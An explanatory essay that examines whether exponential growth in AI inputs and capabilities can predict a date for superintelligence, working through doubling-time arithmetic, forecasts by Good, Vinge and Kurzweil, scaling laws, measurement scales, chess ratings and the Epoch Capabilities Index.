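# Does exponential growth in AI capability predict when superintelligence will arrive?

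## The argument from exponential growth and what it has to assume

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. A program that beats every human chess player but is superhuman at nothing else does not qualify. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though writers differ a good deal over how wide that range must be. Because AGI is a lower bar, a forecast of when it will arrive is not a forecast of when superintelligence will.

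People who expect superintelligence soon often argue that AI has been improving exponentially and so will pass any given level within a few years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a summit in India in February 2026 that "on our current trajectory" early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. As part of his evidence, he told journalists afterwards that an OpenAI model had solved seven of a set of ten research-level mathematics problems. That result is striking, but measuring a growth rate requires more than one score.

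### The premises and the date

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Growth: some quantity Q tracks how capable AI systems are, and Q grows exponentially, doubling every T years.
2. Threshold: AI is superintelligent once Q reaches a certain value, Q*.
3. Continuation: Q goes on doubling every T years until it reaches Q*.
4. Conclusion: superintelligence arrives after a waiting time that anyone can calculate.

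The calculation is short:

waiting time = T × log₂(Q* / Q today)

The number of doublings needed to reach the threshold is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the threshold and today's value. Suppose the best AI system scores 50 on some measure, superintelligence corresponds to a score of 1,600, and the score doubles every six months. The threshold is 32 times today's score, or five doublings away, so reaching it would take two and a half years.

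An error in the doubling time multiplies the whole wait, while an error in the threshold adds only one doubling time for each factor of two. If the threshold is eight times higher, at 12,800, the wait grows by three doublings, or 18 months. If the doubling time is a year instead of six months, the wait doubles to five years. The argument is attractive mainly because it tolerates large errors in the threshold. Two people who disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much capability superintelligence requires disagree by only about ten doublings, which at six months each is five years.

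But each premise can fail separately. To defend the growth premise, a forecaster has to name the quantity, show that "twice as much" is meaningful on its scale (as it is for length but not for degrees Celsius), and show that an exponential fits the record better than other curves. To defend the threshold premise, the forecaster has to justify a value of Q* and show that skill at whatever Q measures, which may be a narrow set of software tasks, carries over to the other mental tasks people do. The continuation premise fails if a shortage of money, electricity or ideas slows growth before Q reaches Q*, so that Q reaches it later than predicted or never. It also fails if AI systems take over AI research and the doubling time shrinks, in which case the predicted date is too late.

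### What "exponential" means

In everyday English, "exponential" often just means "very fast". Merriam-Webster's *Can 'Exponential' Mean 'Lots'?* explains that dictionaries record this loose sense beside the mathematical one because lexicographers follow usage. The loose sense is harmless in ordinary use, but a forecast can't rely on it, because growth that is merely fast has no fixed doubling time to put into the formula.

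Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period, and the factor can be small. Such growth can be "excruciatingly slow", in the words of the blog post *Exponential growth doesn’t mean what you think it means* (2008). A sum that earns 2 percent a year grows exponentially and takes about 35 years to double. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad applied the same rate to machine intelligence and calculated that a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Even with a doubling every two years, it would take twenty. Growth that keeps speeding up is also not necessarily exponential. A quantity that grows as the cube of time speeds up forever, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

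Four kinds of growth matter here.

- Exponential growth follows Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T), where Q₀ is the starting value and the doubling time T stays the same. The increase at any moment is proportional to the present size, and on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis the curve is a straight line.
- Superexponential growth is any growth whose doubling time itself shrinks, so that on the same chart the line bends upwards.
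- Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case of superexponential growth. It follows Q(t) = Q₀ / (1 − t/D) and would reach infinity at the finite date D. The increase is proportional to the square of the present size.
- Logistic growth follows Q(t) = K / (1 + (K/Q₀ − 1) × e^(−kt)), where K is a ceiling and k sets the pace. The curve looks exponential at first, bends at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and levels off.

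The table compares four quantities, one of each kind, that all start at 1 and reach 2 after one year. It gives the number of years each needs to reach higher values.

| Growth | Equation (t in years) | Q = 2 | Q = 4 | Q = 8 | Q = 16 | Q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^t | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Superexponential | 2^(t(t+1)/2) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 / (1 − t/2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.998 |
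| Logistic, ceiling at 10 | 10 / (1 + 9 × 2.25^(−t)) | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | never | never |

The four dates for the second doubling are still within nine months of each other, so noisy data can hide the difference, but the dates for a thousandfold rise range from two years to never. The date formula holds only for the exponential row.

Some writers on superintelligence have seriously proposed hyperbolic growth. Thorstad describes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He also cites a well-known hyperbolic model from 1960, which predicted that world population would become infinite in 2026. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The 1960 model fit past data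 reasonably well, but it wrongly assumed that the growth would continue.

The word "accelerating" is similarly ambiguous. Growth from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 is steady in relative terms, since both steps are doublings, but accelerating in absolute terms, since the second step is larger. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, while superexponential growth accelerates in both. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported that in December 2026 Altman pointed to how much progress had "accelerated this year" and expected it to accelerate again in 2027. He may have meant that AI is still on the same exponential or that its doubling time is falling, and these two readings lead to quite different dates for superintelligence.

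### Soon, sudden and unforeseen

People expected superintelligence before anyone charted AI progress. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, starting an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but this doesn't refute his argument for an intelligence explosion, which depends on a feedback loop that begins whenever the first such machine exists. The argument involves no doubling time and can't be used to predict a date.

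In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued from the steady improvement of computer hardware that greater-than-human intelligence would come within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He used "singularity" to mean a point at which a new reality begins and existing models of the world stop working.

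Vinge's essay applies these premises to computing power, with the power of a human brain as the threshold. At a 1992 workshop he describes, some participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than most people assume, in which case the machines might be short by a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every two years, a gap of a thousand closes in about 20 years, around 2012, and a gap of ten billion takes about 66 years, until around 2058. The wait grows only with the logarithm of the gap, but the two estimates still put the dates 46 years apart. Vinge also knew that the date would not depend on hardware alone. He expected the software to be "a tricky process", with false starts, and to arrive only after the hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. He also described how the continuation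 premise could fail, with engineers unable to automate the design work behind the hardware trend and the performance curves levelling off.

Vinge claimed that superintelligence would arrive by a given date, that it would arrive suddenly, with the old rules thrown away "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and that the event that triggered it would probably be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved. Later writers have often failed to separate these three claims.

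The argument from exponential growth directly concerns only when superintelligence will arrive. A person can believe that it is close without believing that it will be sudden, as Altman appears to. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that humanity was already in the singularity, but according to Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026), he expects the change to come gradually, as AI takes on more research, coding and scientific work. Good's reasoning, by contrast, implies a rapid runaway but gives no date for it. It requires a level of ability at which the runaway begins, and proponents usually place that level near the human one. The survey *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records an objection from a researcher named Walsh, who asked why the human level should be special. An exponential growth curve doesn't resolve this objection, because no value of Q on it differs in kind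 from the one before.

The claim that superintelligence will arrive unforeseen is hard to reconcile with the claim that a chart can predict its date, since everyone who reads the chart would foresee the arrival. Vinge could hold both views because his window was twenty-five years wide, which left plenty of room for surprise. A forecast that names a single year leaves much less room for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), described a related conflict among three schools of thought about the singularity. The first holds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. The second, which he credits to Vinge, holds that nobody can predict what happens once minds smarter than human ones exist. The third, Good's, holds that each improvement in intelligence triggers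 more than one further improvement of similar size, so progress surges. The three schools support one another in their moderate forms but conflict in their strong forms, because anyone who extends today's hardware trend beyond the arrival of smarter-than-human AI assumes that the new minds will not change the pace of progress.

A defender of the date formula could reply that the continuation premise covers only growth up to Q*, so what happens to the curve afterwards does not affect the date. This reply works if AI contributes little to AI research until it is superintelligent. But if AI systems speed up that research before reaching Q*, T changes during the period the formula covers.

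### Quantity, growth and discontinuity

Thorstad begins his criticism by setting out what a believer in the singularity must state before anyone can assess the belief. Following Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) in *Singularity Hypotheses*, he says the believer must specify a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

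In the version Thorstad examines, the quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents, and it grows through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come meaningfully close to the human level. But he objects to very large figures, such as the claim that machine intelligence has grown by a factor of thirty-three million in fifty years. He thinks anyone who makes such a claim must explain what "intelligence" means in a way that makes the figure true and still supports the conclusion. He notes that most advocates of the discontinuity have in mind a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. One pair of authors sets the minimum at two to three orders of magnitude above the human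 level, or about seven to ten doublings.

The claim that superintelligence will bring a discontinuity goes beyond the date argument. Someone could accept all three premises of that argument, expect superintelligence in a given year, and still deny that it will cause a sharp break in history. Eden (2016) reports in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* that the physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to rank this step, on a cosmic scale, above earlier rises in complexity.

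An argument that uses exponential growth to predict a date has to specify what quantity is growing, and this is the requirement that advocates have met least consistently. Eden (2010) asked a philosophy conference in Munich: "What, if anything, can be said to be accelerating?" The answers he later collected from the literature disagree. Good wrote about intelligence, the inventor Ray Kurzweil about computations per second for a fixed sum of money, and others about economic growth or the flow of energy through a system. A doubling time for one of these is not evidence of the doubling time for another. The amount of computation that a fixed sum buys could double every two years while machine intelligence, however it was measured, rose faster, slower or in steps.

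The published reports of Altman's two public forecasts from 2026, one about "our current trajectory" and the other about acceleration through 2027, don't give a quantity, so nobody can supply T or Q* and check the date. By contrast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates several named measures, including the share of research tasks at the AI company Anthropic that AI has automated to various degrees.

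## Naming the quantity: inputs, capabilities and effects

Claims of exponential growth in AI can be about inputs, capabilities or effects. Inputs are the resources used to build AI systems, mainly computing power ("compute"), money and better methods. Capabilities are what the systems can do, which researchers track with test scores, indices and the length of the tasks a system can finish. Effects are the results of using the systems, such as revenue. Superintelligence is a level of capability, so anyone who predicts it from growth in an input or an effect also has to show how that growth translates into capability.

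Writers can easily fail to name the quantity that is growing, or treat one measure as capability in general. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, report that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete doubles every seven months, and infer that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year". A seven-month doubling does multiply a quantity by 3.3 in a year, but the quantity in their data is task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need for the same work. A system that can finish a three-hour task isn't obviously three times as capable as one that can finish a one-hour task. They add that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks.

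### How fast each quantity grows

Most of the input figures below come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026. The figure for algorithmic efficiency (how much compute a given level of performance takes) comes from the 2024 version of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*. The revenue figure comes from *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* by the writer Benjamin Todd, who added up the sales of the leading AI companies except Google.

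| Quantity | Unit | Latest growth rate | Source and date | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: computing per dollar | Chip performance per constant dollar | 1.49× a year since 2023 | Epoch AI, November 2026 | The same budget buys more computing | That anyone can turn the computing into ability |
| Input: training compute | Calculations in one training run | 5× a year since 2020 | Epoch AI, November 2026 | How far companies are pushing known methods | How much abler the resulting models are |
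| Input: algorithmic efficiency | Compute needed for a fixed performance | Worth a doubling of compute every 5 to 14 months | Epoch AI, 2024 | Researchers get the same result with less | That better methods reach a superhuman level |
| Input: spending | Dollars per frontier training run | 3.5× a year | Epoch AI, November 2026 | Investors expect returns | That the expectation is right |
| Input: price of use | Dollars for a fixed performance | Falls 9× to 900× a year, depending on the performance level | Epoch AI, undated | Existing abilities become cheap | New abilities |
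| Capability: test score | Score out of 100 | From 27 (GPT-4, 2023) to 57 (GPT-5, 2025) on one test of general ability | O'Neill and colleagues, 2026 | Progress on the skills in the test | Anything above 100 |
| Capability: Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Points, estimated from many tests | 14 points a year since September 2024 | Epoch AI, November 2026 | Broad progress across tests | That AI is "twice as capable" |
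| Capability: task length | Skilled-human working time | Doubling every 7 months over 2019–2025 | O'Neill and colleagues, 2026 | Systems manage longer tasks of the kind in the test | Equal skill at other kinds of work |
| Effect: revenue | Dollars a year | 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025, 8× annualised in early 2026 | Todd, 2026 | Customers find AI worth paying for | That it outperforms the best humans |
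| Effect: users | People | No exponential rate can last, since world population is a ceiling | – | How widely AI has spread | How able it is |
| Effect: AI's share of code | Percent of new code | No exponential rate can last, since 100 percent is a ceiling | – | Programmers delegate more typing | That AI decides what to build |

Training compute grows much faster than chips improve because companies keep spending more. Spending grows 3.5-fold a year and compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold, so training compute grows about 5.2-fold, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI reports. Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the doublings. If budgets stopped rising but chips kept improving, training compute would double about every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months. At the present rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would be followed in four years by one that costs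 about $150 billion. Epoch AI still thinks the trends will probably continue through 2030.

These rates change over time. Chip performance per dollar hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since. According to Todd, the price of renting computing power used to fall by about 30 percent a year, then rose by 30 percent in four months. A forecaster who used any of these as Q would have got quite different values of T depending on the year.

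Revenue appears to be growing superexponentially, but part of the acceleration may come from adding two companies' revenues together. Todd found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company starts with sales of 10 that triple every year, and another starts with sales of 1 that grow tenfold. Their combined sales go from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, so the yearly growth factor rises from 3.6 to 4.8 and then 6.7, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd likes revenue as a measure because it is hard for companies to game, but it also rises when more firms adopt a model whose abilities haven't changed.

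### Kurzweil's forecast: calculations per second per $1,000

Ray Kurzweil gave his quantity a unit, a curve and a threshold, so readers can check his forecast in a way they can't check Altman's. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation, for 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. He found that this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Because the doubling time was shrinking, he was claiming that growth was faster than exponential.

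Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that each advance in a technology helps people make the next one. "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", the appendix to his 2005 book, puts this into equations, using V for computing speed per dollar and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers.

1. Knowledge makes computers faster: V = c₁W.
2. Faster computers add to knowledge sooner: dW/dt = c₂V.
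3. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth.
4. Spending on computing, N, also grows exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t).
5. If knowledge grows in proportion to N × V, then W = W₀ × exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)).

In the last line the growth rate grows exponentially, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth. The matching formula in his 2001 essay grows more slowly, because its exponent rises with the square of time. He accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve. He expected engineers to stop shrinking transistors by 2019 and switch to another method, such as three-dimensional circuits, as they had switched from vacuum tubes to transistors.

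For the threshold, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result is 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one human brain. He fitted this curve to the twentieth-century data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's curve gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for 2023, about one brain, and about 1.4 × 10²⁶ for 2049, roughly ten billion brains. Both match the dates in his essay. His other texts are less consistent. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) lowered the brain estimate to 10¹⁶ and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much by 2020, but his curve reaches only about a ninth of it by then.

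Kurzweil's two famous dates are 2029, for AI that matches humans, and 2045, for the Singularity. He reached 2029 by allowing software some years to catch up with hardware. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research project AI Impacts, reconstructs the calculation behind 2045 from his book. In that calculation, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, so each year's new computers match the combined computing power of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's new computers are a billion times as powerful as all those brains. Kurzweil placed the Singularity at this second point.

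That last billionfold increase requires 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. This is faster than Kurzweil's own curve, which reaches only 2.4 × 10²⁴ in 2045 and passes 10²⁶ about four years later. AI Impacts also objects that the factor of a billion is arbitrary, since Kurzweil doesn't explain why matching all human brains in the early 2030s would not already transform the world. With that threshold, the same reasoning would have put the Singularity more than a decade earlier.

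### How his predictions have fared

Computing has kept getting cheaper, but the rate hasn't sped up as Kurzweil predicted. He wrote in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every sixteen months, the figure he now uses. The yearly doubling he described in 2005 would have produced a 262,000-fold gain, and his curve required a doubling time of about eleven months by now. Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips since 2023 is even slower, at one doubling every 1.7 years.

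The level is also below the forecast. In Bessemer Venture Partners' interview *AI escape velocity*, Kurzweil put the latest machine on his chart at 130 billion calculations, apparently per second per constant dollar. That is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, about an eightieth of the 10¹⁶ he had forecast for 2023. At sixteen months per doubling, making up a factor of 80 would take a little over eight years and move the milestone to the early 2030s. The size of the miss is uncertain because it depends on what counts as a calculation. For the years after 2000, Kurzweil assumed a simple kind of calculation suited to neural networks, which he thought was at least 100 times cheaper than a conventional one. If the interview figure counts conventional calculations, this difference alone could account for the gap.

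His predictions about capability look better. When he first named 2029, many observers thought machines would never pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell the machine from a person. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first "general AI system" was 2032 by April 2026, down from 2062 six years earlier. The two milestones differ, and 2029 hasn't arrived, but his date no longer looks unusual.

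But AI took a different route from the one he described. He expected scientists to work out the brain's methods region by region, with effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and engineers to copy them. The systems that moved the forecasts were language models trained on enormous amounts of text. The companies that built them spent far more than $1,000 on computing instead of waiting until $1,000 could buy a brain's worth. If AI does match humans around 2029, his date will have been roughly right, even though he derived it from the price of computing, which did not determine how fast AI progressed.

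The main objection to this method is that matching a brain's processing power does not by itself produce a mind, because somebody still has to write or train the software. Kurzweil agreed, and called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He argued that brain scanning was also improving exponentially, so the understanding needed for the software would arrive in time. AI Impacts points out that he never measured the pace of that understanding in years or compared it with the pace of hardware. Insight into how brains work may not grow in proportion to the number of scans.

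Even the hardware threshold is very uncertain. In 2005 Kurzweil mentioned estimates a hundred times lower than his 10¹⁶, and in his appendix he put the requirement for simulating every neuron in detail at 10¹⁹. The range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ spans 17 doublings, or about 22 years at the recent pace.

### From compute to ability

When an input such as compute grows, the resulting growth in capability depends on how the two are related. Suppose capability is proportional to compute raised to some power a. If compute doubles every T years, capability doubles every T/a years, so capability grows more slowly when a is smaller. If capability instead rises with the logarithm of compute, exponential growth in compute produces only linear growth in capability.

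Researchers have studied this relation most closely for language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. A model's "loss" is its average penalty per token, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, provided that developers split the compute well between a bigger model and more training. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss requires about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. With training compute doubling every 5.2 months, that would take almost nine years.

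If better algorithms are equivalent to a further doubling of compute every 5 to 14 months, effective compute grows about 9- to 26-fold a year, but the loss would still fall by only 10 to 15 percent a year.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, refined the relation. For a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and D training tokens, they estimated:

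loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is a floor, because even a perfect reader couldn't fully predict text. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, would lower the loss by 4 percent, to about 1.86, and the floor means no amount of compute could halve it.

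Small falls in loss can bring large gains in useful ability, so these figures don't show that progress in AI has to be slow. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Once a model has mastered spelling and grammar, getting the hard tokens right, such as the one that completes a step in a proof, improves its average only slightly. For example, an earlier model, Gopher, used about the same compute as Chinchilla but had four times as many parameters and trained on far less text. By the formula, Gopher's loss was only 3 percent higher. But on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Gopher answered 60 percent of questions correctly and Chinchilla answered 67.5 percent, which is nearly a fifth fewer mistakes.

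The gain can be larger still in long tasks. If a job has 500 steps and any error makes the whole job fail, a system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes less than 1 percent of such jobs. At 99.5 percent per step, it finishes about 8 percent, twelve times as many.

Slow improvement in loss is no evidence that superintelligence is far away. But we can't infer how fast ability will grow from how fast compute grows, because the gain in ability from additional compute varies with the task and the method of training. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. And while training compute has grown exponentially, the ECI has risen linearly.

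### Chalmers's way around "intelligence"

A believer in superintelligence may reply that we don't need a unit of intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers made this kind of argument in *The Singularity* (2010). After defending Good's intelligence explosion in its usual form, he showed how to restate it for readers who doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing.

The restated argument starts from a self-amplifying capacity, meaning one where an increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Skill at programming AI might be one, because a system that is better at it may be able to build a successor that is better again by at least the same proportion. If such a capacity exists and nothing interrupts the process, it explodes. Other capacities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, explode as well if they rise with the self-amplifying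 one.

Processing speed is an example of a self-amplifying quantity that has a unit. In what Chalmers called a "speed explosion", processors double in speed every two years, and then human-level AI running on those processors takes over their design. The first doubling after that still takes two years, but the designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time the speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. This growth is hyperbolic, but it follows only if design work is the only thing that delays the next generation of chips, and building factories also takes time.

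The restatement is an improvement because it answers the objection that intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, and it replaces a vague claim about "intelligence" with one that researchers could in principle test. They could name a capacity and check whether better systems build proportionately better successors. But the restatement doesn't establish that any capacity meets this condition. If a system 10 percent better than its designers can build a successor only 5 percent better than itself, and the gains keep halving, the total improvement levels off at about 21 percent. Thorstad concludes that growth assumptions of this kind lack support and that Chalmers's defence doesn't overcome the case for scepticism.

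The correlation also needs its own evidence, because programming skill and scientific reasoning may rise together across today's systems and still diverge at levels that no system has reached. One capacity could then explode without bringing the breadth that superintelligence requires. *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a reply to Chalmers, examines what it could mean for intelligence to explode at all, a question he had left aside.

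The argument still requires measuring something even if its defenders drop the word "intelligence". A defender who picks programming skill instead has to explain what 10 percent more of it means before calling an increase "proportionate". Predicting a date from the argument also requires the size of the gain per generation and the time each generation takes, which Chalmers's definition doesn't specify.

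## Checking the scale: when capability can be called exponential

The claim that AI capability grows exponentially makes sense only on a scale where one system can meaningfully be said to have twice the capability of another. Many familiar scales don't meet this condition. Three kinds of scale matter here.

- An ordinal scale gives only an order. The places in a race show that the winner beat the runner-up, but not whether the gap was a second or a minute.
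- On an interval scale, equal differences also mean equal amounts. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because the zero is just the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, and the apparent doubling becomes a rise of 36 percent.
- A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. A 20-metre rope is twice as long as a 10-metre rope in any unit.

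A doubling time is meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. On an interval scale, the zero is arbitrary, so a forecaster can say that the yearly gains are doubling but not that the quantity itself is. For example, moving the zero by 100 turns scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8 into 101, 102, 104 and 108. The gains still double, but the score now grows by only 1 to 4 percent at each step.

### Stretching the scale

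On an ordinal scale, even the shape of the curve is arbitrary. Suppose five AI models are released a year apart, each better than the last, and we know nothing else about them. The table shows their scores on four scales, all of which put them in the right order.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | How progress looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Linear |
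| 2^A | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Exponential |
| 100 × (1 − 1/2^A) | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | 93.8 | 96.9 | Levelling off |
| 60 / (6 − A) | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 | Hyperbolic, infinite in year 6 |

If we know only the order, no row is more accurate than another. More generally, Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten points out in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (CITP Blog, 2018) that anyone can turn a linearly growing measure into an exponentially growing one by exponentiating it, and can reverse the change by taking logarithms. Someone who calls progress exponential has to justify their choice of scale.

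Doubling has a clear meaning for a percentage score, since the score has a real zero and 40 correct answers are twice as many as 20. But the score can't double for long, because it can't exceed 100. A score of 5 percent can double only four times, to 80. Often there is even less room. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that random guessing earns 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options, which leaves only two doublings before a perfect score. They also note that faulty questions can put the real ceiling below 100.

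When scores flatten near the top of a test, AI progress has not necessarily slowed. Suppose successive models score 50, 91, 99 and 99.9 percent. The gains shrink from 41 points to 8 and then to less than 1, but the number of right answers for each wrong one rises from 1 to about 10, 100 and 1,000. The last step cuts errors to a tenth, which matters a great deal for a system that reads medical scans. Felten himself thought the error rate was the natural measure for image recognition, and an error rate can keep halving indefinitely.

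### Chess: linear ratings, exponential odds

The record of computer chess can support both descriptions. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The computing power the programs used grew by 38 percent a year on average, doubling about every 2.2 years. Their playing strength rose by 37.6 Elo points a year.

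The Elo system, which chess officials adopted to rate human players, predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and the prediction follows this formula:

A's expected points / B's expected points = 10^((A's rating − B's rating) / 400)

An Elo rating is a logarithm of odds. A player who is 100 rating points ahead should take 64 percent of the game points. A lead of 400 means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. When a program's rating grows linearly, by 37.6 points a year, its odds against an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, by a factor of 1.24 a year, and double every 3.2 years.

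Felten had started this argument in an earlier CITP Blog post. He showed that chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for over thirty years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially, and he took this as evidence that exponential inputs can yield linear gains. If designing better machines works the same way, he argued, self-improving AI would speed up only slightly instead of exploding. Readers objected that linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in quality. Felten agreed that an exponentiated rating, which he named "ExpElo", would predict results just as well. He still preferred Elo as the natural measure because officials had chosen it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide.

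This defence is weak because the classes fit either description. Each class of 200 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 3.2. People also label loudness in equal steps, although every ten decibels multiplies the sound power by ten.

Felten's point about diminishing returns still holds when output is measured in odds. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points, which multiplies the odds by only about four. Returns diminish partly because of how chess programs search. A program that considers ten moves at each turn has to evaluate 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead.

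Weather forecasting gives cleaner evidence because forecast errors are measured in degrees, which avoids the choice between a rating and its exponential. In the same study, each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error of American three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. The error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produced roughly linear improvement on a physical scale.

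Chess ratings also have a ceiling, because neither Elo ratings nor odds can grow forever against an opponent who never errs. Felten considered a player who errs on 1 percent of moves. In fifty-move games against a perfect opponent, this player would make no mistakes in about half the games and should at least break even in those. The player would therefore score at least a quarter of all the points, which is within about 200 Elo points of perfect play. Felten cited an estimate of 3,600 for perfect play and expected programs, then rated around 3,400 to 3,500, to level off within a few years. Thompson and colleagues reported a rating of 3,547 for the best program in July 2021, compared with a human record of 2,882. Different rating lists are not strictly comparable, so that figure doesn't establish whether programs had begun to level off.

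### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Outside games, researchers mostly test AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats a benchmark much as Elo treats an opponent. Ho and colleagues describe the method in four steps.

1. Collect scores. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible pairs, because no one runs every model on every test.
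2. Assume a link between ability and score. For model m and benchmark b, score = σ(α × (C − D)). Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) keeps every score between 0 and 100 percent.
3. Find the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores together. Overlaps do the stitching. If an old model and a newer one share one benchmark, and the newer one shares a harder benchmark with the latest model, the fit can compare the oldest with the latest.
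4. Fix the scale by convention. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing every α by it. Someone has to pick a zero and a unit.

If a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50 percent. With α set to 1, the expected score rises to 73 percent for a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty and 88 percent for a model two units above it.

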